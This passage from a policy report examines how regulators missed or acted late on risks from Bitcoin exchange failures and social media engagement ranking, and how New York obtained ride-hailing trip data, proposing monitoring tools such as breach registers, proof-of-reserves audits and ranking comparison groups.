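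In a later study of 80 exchanges, with data up to March 2015, Moore and colleagues counted breaches and closures by quarter. Thirty-eight exchanges had closed and 25 had suffered breaches. A breach raised the odds that an exchange would close in the same quarter about 13-fold, an effect the earlier, smaller study had been unable to establish. The earlier link between volume and breaches disappeared, though higher volume still went with a lower chance of closing. Moore and Christin had identified Mt. Gox and Intersango as less likely to close than other exchanges, but both had closed by March 2014, and the later study lists neither as having repaid its customers.

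### Mt. Gox and the absent consumer bureau

Mt. Gox filed for bankruptcy in February 2014. It reported losing 850,000 bitcoins in a security breach, worth more than $460 million and nearly all belonging to customers, and then found 200,000 of them in an unused wallet. In 2023 US prosecutors unsealed charges against two Russian men over the theft of about 647,000 bitcoins from the exchange, beginning in September 2011. If the charges are right, coins were already missing when Moore and Christin collected their data. Creditors waited until July 2024 for the first repayments in bitcoin.

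In May 2013, nine months before Mt. Gox failed, American agents seized $5.1 million from the accounts of its US subsidiary because the subsidiary was running an unlicensed money business. FinCEN's rules gave them a reason to check whether Mt. Gox had registered, but nobody had a duty to check whether it could pay its customers, and registering as a money transmitter would not have shown that.

GAO's *Virtual Currencies*, a May 2014 report by the US Congress's audit office, found that federal interagency groups on virtual currency had concentrated on money laundering and other crime and had not focused on risks to consumers. The FBI had set up a working group in 2012 that met about every three months, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had an internal group of about 50 people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for consumer risks, had generally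 not taken part in the interagency groups. GAO recommended that it join the relevant ones, and the CFPB agreed.

GAO attributes the bureau's absence partly to the few complaints it had received. In February 2014 its staff searched about 290,000 complaints and found 14 that mentioned Bitcoin or virtual currency. The complaint system was not designed for such products, and people do not usually complain about missing money until they try to withdraw it. Moore and Christin's count of failed exchanges had already been public for months when the staff ran this search.

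The officials' focus on money laundering was partly defensible. In May 2013 they shut down Liberty Reserve, an online currency accused of moving more than $6 billion in criminal proceeds. The best-known exchange theft of the previous year, at Bitfloor, had cost $250,000. Anyone comparing the two that spring would have put money laundering first. But the officials could have looked into custody by bringing just one more agency to a meeting, and state regulators and the European Banking Authority had warned consumers by April 2014.

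### FTX and the customers who got their coins back

FTX was one of the world's largest exchanges when it filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned Alameda Research, a trading firm. At his trial, prosecutors showed that a setting in FTX's software let Alameda's account go below zero, so Alameda could spend other customers' deposits. About $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

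FTX did not disclose its shortfall, which was visible only in its private records. Customers saw normal balances on their screens until they all tried to withdraw at once. The general risk of such shortfalls had been public for a decade, but when FTX failed, the United States still had no federal statute requiring exchanges to keep customers' coins separate from their own.

After the Mt. Gox exchange failed, Japan's parliament passed a law, in force from April 2017, that required exchanges to register, keep customers' assets separate from their own and undergo regular audits. In January 2018 thieves took about $530 million from Coincheck, an exchange whose registration was still pending. Parliament then tightened the law from May 2020, requiring exchanges to keep at least 95% of customers' coins offline, match the rest with coins of their own and give customers first claim on the coins if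 the exchange failed.

FTX bought Liquid, a registered Japanese exchange, in 2022 and renamed its operating company FTX Japan. As the parent collapsed, the Japanese regulator ordered FTX Japan to suspend business and keep its assets in the country. In December the company announced that the parent's American bankruptcy lawyers had agreed that customers' assets should not be part of FTX Japan's estate, because of how it held them and because of property rights under Japanese law (Cryptonewz, 2022). Under FTX Japan's timetable, customers then had to confirm their balances and move them to a new or existing account on the Liquid platform.

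FTX Japan reopened withdrawals on 21 February 2023, 101 days after the bankruptcy filing. Customers with verified accounts could withdraw cash and coins one-to-one, based on their balances as of 12 November 2022 (FTX Japan, 2023). The company later changed owners and became Custodiem, which was still offering customers their full balances in March 2026 (Custodiem, 2026).

Customers of the main exchange waited longer than those of FTX Japan, who could withdraw their bitcoin itself. The liquidators of FTX's Bahamas company planned a first payment to smaller customers on 18 February 2025, at about 120% of the value of their claims, according to PwC's *Announcement* (2025). The 120% is misleading because the process valued claims at November 2022 prices, when a bitcoin was worth about $17,000. A customer with one bitcoin therefore received about $20,000 when a bitcoin cost about $95,000.

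Blockworks' *FTX Japan Becomes First in Group To Resume Withdrawals* treats the reopening as a small win for the Japanese regulator and its rule on separating customer assets. That is probably right, but one subsidiary is weak evidence. FTX had owned the subsidiary for less than a year and may not have had time to drain it. The Bahamas had also registered FTX under a law for digital asset businesses, so a licensing law was not enough. Japan's rules do not stop theft either. In 2024 thieves took about $305 million from the registered exchange DMM Bitcoin, whose parent group covered the loss. Japan did make sure that customers of a failed or robbed exchange had something to recover.

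### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. Some issuers hold a dollar's worth of safe assets for each coin. TerraUSD instead relied on a sister coin, Luna, and anyone could swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna. This works only while people want Luna. If many holders swap at once, the new supply pushes down Luna's price, so each later swap creates even more Luna, and both coins can fall towards zero. Both collapsed this way in May 2022, destroying roughly $40 billion of market value.

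TerraUSD's weakness was public before it collapsed. Iron, a similar but smaller coin, had collapsed in June 2021, and the legal scholar Ryan Clements published an article titled *Built to Fail* that year. TerraUSD had also slipped from its one-dollar price in May 2021. Its founder, Do Kwon, presented the recovery as proof that the mechanism worked, but a trading firm had quietly bought large amounts of the coin to restore the price. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025. A regulator with access to the trading records could have learned of the rescue a year before the collapse.

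### What early rules cost, and the law in December 2026

New York was the first American state to write a special licence for virtual currency businesses. GAO noted in May 2014 that the state was drafting one, and the final rule, the BitLicense, came out in June 2015. A licensed company must hold coins of the same type and amount as it owes its customers and may not lend or spend them, requirements that would have mattered at Mt. Gox and FTX.

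New York's BitLicense was expensive for start-ups. The application fee was $5,000, but companies put the full cost of applying at around $100,000. At least ten businesses, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers in the summer of 2015, and the state had granted only four BitLicenses by the end of 2017. Jerry Brito had warned the Senate in 2013 that the United States could lose its lead to countries such as China and Canada if its rules hampered Bitcoin. He seems to have been wrong about China, which closed its own exchanges in 2017, but New Yorkers did have fewer companies to choose from.

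New York's licensing rules had some benefit, since FTX never opened to customers there. But Gemini, which the state supervised, ran a programme in which customers lent out their coins, and at least 29,000 New Yorkers lost access to theirs in November 2022 when the borrower stopped withdrawals. Much of the burden of the rules came from procedure and delay. A regulator could have required every exchange to hold assets matching its customers' deposits without also requiring a licence that took years to get.

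The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to exchanges since December 2024. Transitional arrangements for existing firms ended in July 2026, and an exchange now generally needs authorisation to serve customers in the EU. It must keep customers' coins separate from its own and out of reach of its creditors, and it is liable for losses it causes. Stablecoin issuers must hold reserves and redeem coins at face value.

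In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers of payment stablecoins to back each coin with cash or similarly safe assets and to publish monthly what their reserves contain. The act takes effect by 18 January 2027. Congress also ordered the Treasury to study coins built like TerraUSD. A wider bill, the CLARITY Act, which passed the House of Representatives in July 2025, would require exchanges to keep customers' assets with qualified custodians. FinCEN's 2013 guidance was still in place in June 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *FinCEN 2013 Virtual Currency Guidance* (2026), though later guidance has supplemented it.

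These dates give the lags:

| | Criminal use | Loss of customers' coins |
|---|---|---|
| First usable signal | June 2011 | End of 2011 |
| Who held it | Journalists, senators, then the FBI | Anyone who read the trade data and forums |
| First binding rule | March 2013 (US) | June 2015 (New York), April 2017 (Japan), December 2024 (EU) |
| Lag | 21 months | About 3½, 5 and 13 years |

Bitcoin itself was always hard to change because no company runs it. The exchanges were ordinary companies, and they became hard to change sometime between 2017 and 2022, at least five years after the risk became visible. Japan imposed its rules in 2017 without destroying its industry, but by 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of the largest political donors in the United States. The obstacle to protecting customers was that no agency responsible for doing so was looking at the exchanges.

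### Monitoring that would have helped

The easiest improvement would have been a public breach register, to which every exchange had to report any loss of customers' coins, with the date and amount, within a few days. Moore and colleagues had to reconstruct such a list by running 370 searches of a Bitcoin forum and then reading news articles. Voluntary disclosure can miss breaches. Bitcoin-24.com suffered one on 25 October 2012 but did not reveal it until 4 March 2013, so the 2013 study had counted the exchange as never breached. EU exchanges must now report major computer incidents to the authorities, which gives regulators some of this information but does not make it public.

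A register would have been little use against FTX, where the loss was an internal transfer that its managers wanted to hide. Regularly comparing what an exchange holds with what it owes applies to both failures. Bitcoin makes the holdings easy to check, because an exchange can prove that it controls coins on the public ledger by moving them or signing a message with their keys. Mt. Gox did this in June 2011, when it moved 424,242 bitcoins to reassure customers after the hack. But it never published what it owed, so nobody could tell whether it held enough to cover its debts.

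Proving the debts without publishing everyone's account takes more care. Suppose an exchange owes four customers 3, 5, 2 and 10 bitcoins:

1. It turns each customer's identity and balance into a digital fingerprint, with the balance attached.
2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs and adds the balances, giving one pair worth 8 and another worth 12.
3. It combines the pairs into a single fingerprint with a total of 20, and publishes it.
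4. It gives the customer who is owed 3 the neighbouring entry (5) and the other pair's total (12). The customer recomputes the published fingerprint and confirms that the 3 is in the total.
5. An auditor checks that the exchange controls at least 20 bitcoins.

An exchange could leave some customers out and hope they never check. If each customer has a 1% chance of checking, hiding 100 accounts gives a 63% chance that at least one of them notices, and hiding 500 gives more than 99%. An exchange that hides dormant accounts is less likely to be caught. It could also borrow coins for the day of the test, so an auditor should choose the dates at random and ask about loans.

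Negative balances need an explicit ban. FTX's books could be made to add up because Alameda's enormous debt was counted as a negative balance, which offset what FTX owed everyone else. Exchanges also owe customers ordinary money, which does not appear on any public ledger, so the auditor has to check bank accounts as well. Under those conditions, comparing Mt. Gox's holdings with what it owed customers every three months would probably have exposed the missing coins by 2012 or 2013, when far fewer people had money there.

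## Social media ranking: evidence held inside the platforms

Facebook and Twitter held the records on the software that decides which posts each user sees first. They constantly ran experiments on their own users and chose what to publish. Nobody outside the companies could assess this software from public information, the way an official in 2012 could count failed Bitcoin exchanges from public web pages.

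### How engagement ranking works

Engagement is anything users do to a post that a company can count, such as liking it, commenting on it or sharing it. Twitter at first showed people the posts of the accounts they followed, newest first. Engagement ranking replaces that order with a forecast of what each user will do. Notes on a Facebook webinar for news publishers describe roughly these steps:

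1. Collect the posts available to the user from friends, groups and pages.
2. Note facts about each post and the user's situation, such as who posted it, when, and how good the internet connection is.
3. Estimate from those facts the chance that this user will like the post, comment on it or share it.
4. Multiply each chance by a weight, add up the products, and sort the posts by the sum.

The ranking weights reflect what the company wants more of. Facebook reset them in January 2018, after its users began to like, comment and reshare less. Snopes quotes the public announcement, in which Facebook promised to favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Internally, Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions".

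Metz's CNN report on leaked documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives Facebook's ranking weights for the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned 5, a reply to an event invitation earned 15, and a comment with at least five different words earned 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, another summary of leaked documents, also gives 5 points for a reshare, and 15 to 30 for a comment, depending on its length.

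In this example, a friend's holiday photo and an argument about a local school compete for one user's attention. The chances below are invented, but the weights are Facebook's.

| Action | Weight | Chance, photo | Points | Chance, argument | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 3% | 0.15 |
| Plain reshare | 5 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.05 |
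| Long comment | 30 | 0.5% | 0.15 | 3% | 0.90 |
| Score | | | 0.36 | | 1.12 |

The user is five times as likely to like the photo, but the argument scores three times as high because one long comment counts as much as 30 likes. The argument's score falls to 0.56 if the people arguing belong to the user's group, which still ranks it above the photo, and to 0.34 if they are strangers, which ranks it just below. These scores take a friend's multiplier as 1.

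The formula has no term for hostility. A photo of a newborn baby that drew congratulations from 5% of viewers would score 1.71 and beat both posts. Arguments score well only because they make people write. For the same reason, Facebook's later decision to give the angry emoji no points could not have changed much by itself. Even if every reaction to the school post were angry, the change would lower its score only from 1.12 to 0.97.

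Facebook's real system had many more terms, and the company kept adjusting it, so the example shows only the direction of the effect, not its size.

### Warnings inside Facebook

The earliest dated warning came in 2016, when Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of the large German political groups on the site. In her presentation, she attributed "64% of all extremist group joins" to the company's own recommendation tools, which suggest groups to join. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a *Wall Street Journal* article, made her findings public in May 2020.

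The 64% figure overstates how many people joined extremist groups because of Facebook's suggestions, since some would have found the groups anyway. If suggestions also led to 64% of the joins to gardening groups, the tools had no special tendency to promote extremists. Facebook could have measured the effect of the suggestions by hiding them from a random sample of users, and the figure was more than high enough to justify that test.

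In 2017 and 2018, Facebook studied divisive behaviour through a task force called Common Ground and new "Integrity Teams". A 2018 slide for executives contained the warning that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". A user who interacted with 1,500 posts had more influence on the ranking than one who interacted with 15. To address this, a proposal called Sparing Sharing would have reduced the spread of posts favoured mainly by hyperactive users, who were far more partisan than average. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved the proposal with the weighting cut by 80%.

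Joel Kaplan, the policy chief, thought some of these efforts were paternalistic. Others at the company worried that engineers would let their own politics into the ranking, and in the United States several of the changes would have affected conservatives more. These worries are reasonable, and a government that wrote rules about divisive posts would face them too, probably in a worse form.

After the 2018 weights took effect, Facebook responded faster to falling use than to signs that its ranking rewarded outrage. In April 2018 staff found that the new ranking was reducing the number of people in India who used the Android app each day. By the end of September the company had introduced a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. In November staff asked in an internal memo whether Facebook rewarded outrage. They found that links to the news site BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments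 under them were more negative, and that the same problem affected other publishers. An April 2019 note collected complaints from European political parties, including one Polish party whose social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. But the angry emoji kept some of its ranking points until about October 2020, when Facebook planned to cut them to zero. According to Metz, staff had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 was more "externally defendable".

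None of this evidence came from an experiment on political effects. Bad news may attract both clicks and angry comments regardless of ranking, and political parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own attack posts. Facebook had tested versions of the formula on some users before launch, so it could have run a better study.

These documents became public in the autumn of 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed them to the US securities regulator and Congress. No American agency supervised feed ranking, so none could have demanded them earlier. The dating procedure therefore gives each signal two dates, 2016 and 2020 for the group suggestions and 2018 and 2021 for the ranking weights. The miss is classed as "withheld".

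It is harder to say when change became difficult. Facebook passed a billion monthly users in 2012, before Lee made her finding, which suggests that control already came too late. But the formula stayed very easy to change, and a team put together the 2018 version in just over a month. The business that depended on engagement had become entrenched, and the Common Ground team described some of its own proposals as "antigrowth".

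### Myanmar

In Myanmar, the warnings came from outside Facebook. The site spread there with cheap mobile phones, and people used it more to read the news than to keep up with friends. In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary maker, told a senior Facebook executive about hate speech against Muslims on the site. Matt Schissler, an aid worker, repeated the warning in 2014. That July a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook, and two people died in the riots that followed in Mandalay. In May 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the role radio had in the Rwandan genocide. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for Facebook spoke Burmese.

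In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A year later a United Nations fact-finding mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate and its response as slow and ineffective. The company had first received specific warnings nearly five years earlier.

There is little evidence of how much ranking contributed to the problem in Myanmar, a large part of which was that almost nobody at Facebook could read the posts. But ranking did reward mocking reactions as much as loving ones. An internal note from December 2019 explained that people in Myanmar see a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, and at that time every reaction emoji carried the same weight.

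Stronger powers for a national regulator would not have helped, because Myanmar's own army was running some of the hateful pages. The company saw the warning signs and could have acted, but no trustworthy authority could make it do so.

### Twitter's comparison group

When Twitter introduced ranked feeds in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of its users worldwide, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Five years later, the company's researchers published results from this comparison group, which then included nearly two million daily users, in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021). A journal version followed in 2022.

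They compared the group with a sample of 4% of accounts that had ranked feeds. They measured the share of each group that saw at least one tweet from a given set. If 10% of the comparison group and 25% of the ranked group saw at least one of a party's tweets, the party's amplification was 150%. An amplification of 0% would mean that the tweets reached the same share of both groups.

The researchers measured how much ranking amplified 3,634 accounts of elected legislators in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020. In six of the seven, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour). The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Contrary to a common belief about these systems, ranking generally amplified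 far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

Individual right-wing politicians did not get significantly more amplification than left-wing ones. This can be consistent with a difference between parties, because a party's amplification depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in a party each reach the same 10 people without ranking and 20 people with it, so each has an amplification of 100%. If both reach the same 20 people with ranking, the party's amplification is also 100%. If they reach two separate groups of 20, the party reaches 40 people and its amplification is 300%.

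The measured differences are probably too small, because people in the comparison group still read tweets that others had found through ranking. Twitter had also used the group to improve its ranking, so the ranking kept changing. The data show who saw which tweets, but not whether the tweets changed anyone's mind.

Even so, it was the best tool anyone had for monitoring a ranked feed, and it had existed since the day the feature launched. There is no public record of a regulator asking for its results in those five years. Election authorities in seven countries could have used it to learn which parties gained reach. The only obstacles were that they had no right to the data and perhaps did not know it existed.

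### What the feed experiments found

Whether ranking changes political attitudes is a separate question, and here the evidence is mixed.

Academics working with Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest studies during the 2020 American election and published them in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. In one, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part for three months, and some of them got a chronological feed. Those given the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms, saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their polarisation and other political attitudes did not change detectably. In another study, cutting what Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third also had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

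*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) asked about 800 Twitter users for their reactions to posts from both their ranked and their chronological feeds. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked for them. However, the chronological feed let in spam that the ranking kept out.

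In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) without asking the platform. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hatred of the other party, and moved them up or down the feed. The 1,256 participants used it for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Seeing fewer such posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points colder.

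In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Because 24% of them already used the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

Switching users from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved their opinions on policy and current events towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those who were switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect. People who had followed conservative activists because of the ranked feed kept following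 them, so their chronological feeds still contained those accounts. Neither switch changed party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

| Experiment | Users | Length | Change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | About 44,000 | 3 months | Ranking off | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | 1,256 | 10 days | Hostile posts moved up or down | About 2 points in 100 |
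| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Ranking on | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Ranking off | None detected |

These results are more consistent than they first appear. Both experiments that turned ranking off found no effect, as we would expect if ranking mainly affects whom people follow. The studies also measured different outcomes. The University of St.Gallen's account of the X study suggests that opinions about current news shift faster than party identity, which may take far longer than a few weeks to change. Piccardi and colleagues did shift feelings about the other party in ten days, but they changed only the hostile posts, whereas replacing a whole feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and these effects may have cancelled out.

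To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* standard deviations, an experiment needs roughly 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group. With about 600 people per group, as in the ranking-on half of the X study, an experiment can reliably detect a shift of about 0.16 standard deviations, which is larger than the shift the study found. Adjusting for people's earlier views helps detect smaller shifts, but small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The users in that half had also mostly avoided the default feed, so they may be unusual. It would be good to replicate the result before basing a law on it.

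All of these experiments also miss any effect of ranking on what politicians write, because they change the feed of one user at a time while everyone else's stays the same. If the Polish party was right, the 2018 weights did their harm by changing what politicians wrote, and a user with a chronological feed would have read the same attack posts as everyone else. Only a comparison between whole networks, such as countries that got the change at different times, could measure that harm.

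The Meta result also depends on how Meta ranked posts at the time. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that the company had introduced emergency measures around the 2020 election that reduced misinformation in the ordinary ranked feed. The Meta study therefore compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that contained less misinformation than usual, which readers of the original paper could not have known.

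### Who can get the data

For several years outsiders depended mainly on CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook bought in 2016 that tracked how many reactions public posts received. Journalists used it to show which pages drew the most reactions, but it never showed how many people had seen a post. Meta closed it in August 2024, less than three months before an American presidential election, and offered a replacement that most newsrooms could not use.

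The European Union's Digital Services Act is the first law that gives a regulator real access to ranking. Its main duties apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. These companies must assess the systemic risks their algorithms create, reduce those risks, pay for independent audits, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The first platforms had to comply from late August 2023, about seven years after Lee's presentation and three after the newspaper reported it.

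Under Article 40 of the act, a researcher who wants a platform's data applies to a national authority, which checks the applicant's independence, data security and purpose, and then sends the request to the platform. The platform can ask for changes if it does not hold the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. The Commission's detailed rules of 2025 list the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to different users, among the data that researchers may request. But researchers can ask only for the results of tests that a company has run, and Article 40 does not require a company to keep a comparison group.

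In a conference talk reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, called the act's data access provision helpful but imperfect. One weakness is that the act never defines "data". According to a summary of Annabell (2026), *Regulating a floating signifier*, platforms use this gap to offer aggregated, ready-made datasets, which are of little use to someone who wants to know what a particular teenager saw. The companies also write their own risk assessments. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found the 2026 reports so long and legalistic that they built an AI search tool to get through them.

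### Enforcement and the American trials

In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, for transparency failures that included obstacles to researchers. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, is challenging the fine and that the American government has joined the challenge. The Commission approved an action plan from X in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

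Action on ranking and design has come more slowly. The EU has made a preliminary finding that "addictive design" on Facebook and Instagram breaches its digital rules (Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). In November 2026 the Commission said that TikTok's recommendations risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, and told the company to change its main feed. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Later that month the Commission made some of Meta's commitments legally binding, but these concern how users report illegal posts and appeal against moderation (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). In its preliminary findings of October 2025, the Commission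 had also criticised Meta's data access for researchers.

In the United States, private plaintiffs and state governments acted first, through the courts. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. The verdict came a day after one against Meta in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million award (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). A Florida teenager dropped a second case days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled, leaving Meta as the only defendant (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026).

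In the largest case, Meta settled with the states in August, midway through a trial in Oakland. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports a guaranteed payment of $12 billion, plus about $5 billion that depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties. Meta denied the allegations. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed, and an independent auditor will have access to the company's staff, systems and raw data. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it must write a plan to correct any serious weakness. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

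These cases concern the mental health of young people, so they provide little evidence about politics, and a jury's finding about one woman is not an estimate of the effect on millions. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) traces the states' lawsuit to an investigation that followed the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 reports on what Meta knew. Those reports relied on documents Haugen leaked, and without them the states would have had far less reason to investigate.

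### Monitoring that would have helped

A law could have required every large platform to keep a comparison group for each major ranking change, as Twitter did voluntarily. The group needs to be large and to last for years, and someone has to measure more than clicks. If one in fifty of the two million users Twitter kept off ranked feeds had answered a yearly survey, there would have been 40,000 replies. With as many replies from users with ranked feeds, the survey would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the groups. The 2020 Meta studies, which lasted three months, could not have detected a difference that small.

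Users in the group would miss improvements as well as harms. Some would leave over several years, and those who remained might differ from everyone else. To measure effects that spread through a whole network, the law would also have to require staggered launches. If Facebook had introduced the 2018 weights in some European countries a year before others, researchers could have compared the tone of party posts in the two sets of countries. That would have tested the Polish complaint properly. Facebook would also have lost a year's extra engagement in the countries that waited, which is the main reason a company would not stagger a launch unprompted. Regulators could ask for similar groups when companies deploy AI agents.

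A log of ranking changes would be much cheaper. For each change, the company would record the date, the old and new weights, the purpose, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. With a log, the 2020 researchers would have known about Meta's emergency measures, and a regulator would have seen that Facebook corrected a fall in Indian app use within months but left the angry emoji alone for nearly two years after the outrage memo. Spammers would exploit published weights, so only the regulator and vetted researchers should see current ones. Modern ranking models retrain constantly, so a log of every parameter would be useless. The log would have to record the objectives the company sets for the model.

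Users can also donate their own data, which needs no cooperation from the platform. In the X experiment, 784 participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they saw. From those files, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promotes conservative posts and demotes those of traditional media. However, volunteers are not typical users, and a desktop browser extension cannot record what people read in a phone app. A platform can also shut the project down. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers. A rule that protects such projects from a platform's terms of service would cost taxpayers almost nothing, and it would work even where a company keeps no comparison group and a regulator has no power to demand one.

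## Ride-hailing: traffic, pay and the fight over trip data

Like Facebook, Uber and Lyft held the best evidence of their own effects, but they needed permission from a public authority to carry passengers for money. New York required them to hand over trip records as a condition of that permission. San Francisco had no such power, so its officials had to learn from university researchers how many of the apps' cars were on the city's streets.

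### Who pays for an empty car

A passenger enters a destination in the app. The company's software quotes a fare, offers the trip to a nearby driver, charges the passenger's card and passes part of the fare to the driver. When requests outnumber free cars in an area, the fare rises, which attracts drivers and deters some passengers. Drivers supply their cars and pay for fuel, insurance and repairs, and the companies treat them as self-employed.

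Passengers like short waits, which require idle cars nearby. Under this arrangement the company pays nothing for the idling, while drivers earn nothing between trips and the extra cars delay other traffic. In Manhattan south of 96th Street in 2018, a driver spent almost 14 minutes without a passenger for every 20-minute trip, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation's *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York’s For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019). Anyone who understood the contract could have predicted some extra traffic and some low pay, but nobody could know how much in advance, because that depended on how many cars would join.

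In October 2010, a few months after Uber launched in San Francisco, city and state regulators ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In September 2013 the California Public Utilities Commission created a new kind of licence for such companies, which required background checks, insurance and yearly reports on trips. The delay of almost three years came from disagreement about what to do rather than a lack of evidence.

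### New York clears the apps, then caps them

Uber reached New York in 2011. Its drivers needed commercial licences, but the cap of about 13,600 yellow taxis did not apply to them. From 31 December 2014, the city required every base that dispatched hired cars to file a record of each trip, monthly at first and weekly after July 2015 (New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, *TLC Launches For-Hire Vehicle Trip Record Submission Process*, 2015). Uber refused, and in January 2015 the city suspended five of its six bases (Engadget, *New York City suspends five Uber hubs until they divulge trip info*, 2015). Uber objected that the records would help its competitors and violate drivers' privacy. It won a reprieve and began to file soon afterwards.

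That summer Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a plan to limit the growth of hired-car fleets to 1% during a year-long traffic study. Uber, which was already dispatching 25,000 cars, fought the plan with advertisements and a mock feature in its app that showed New Yorkers the long waits the company predicted. On 22 July, the day before the council's scheduled vote, the city dropped the cap in return for a four-month study and more trip data (Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015)).

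The City of New York's *For-Hire Vehicle Transportation Study* (2016) concluded that ride-hailing apps contributed to congestion in central Manhattan but "did not drive the recent increase". Taxi speeds there had fallen by nearly 10% in two years. The city attributed the slowdown to deliveries, construction, tourism and population growth. It reasoned that app trips were mostly replacing yellow taxi trips, so the total distance driven had stayed flat between 2014 and 2015.

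That flat total was partly an assumption. The city had records for taxis and Uber, but not for the private cars and trucks that accounted for most of the driving. It estimated those by drawing a straight line between a traffic model's figures for 2010 and 2020, a method that cannot show a sudden change. It then adjusted the private-car estimate for the trips that surveyed residents had moved to the apps. The measurements also covered only three months, August to October 2015.

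Readers thought the result was stronger than it was. Mays (2016), in *City Study Thwarts Pols' Accusation That Uber Causes Traffic Congestion*, reported that the $2 million study found that ride-hailing services "do not contribute to traffic congestion", although the city had written that they did contribute to it.

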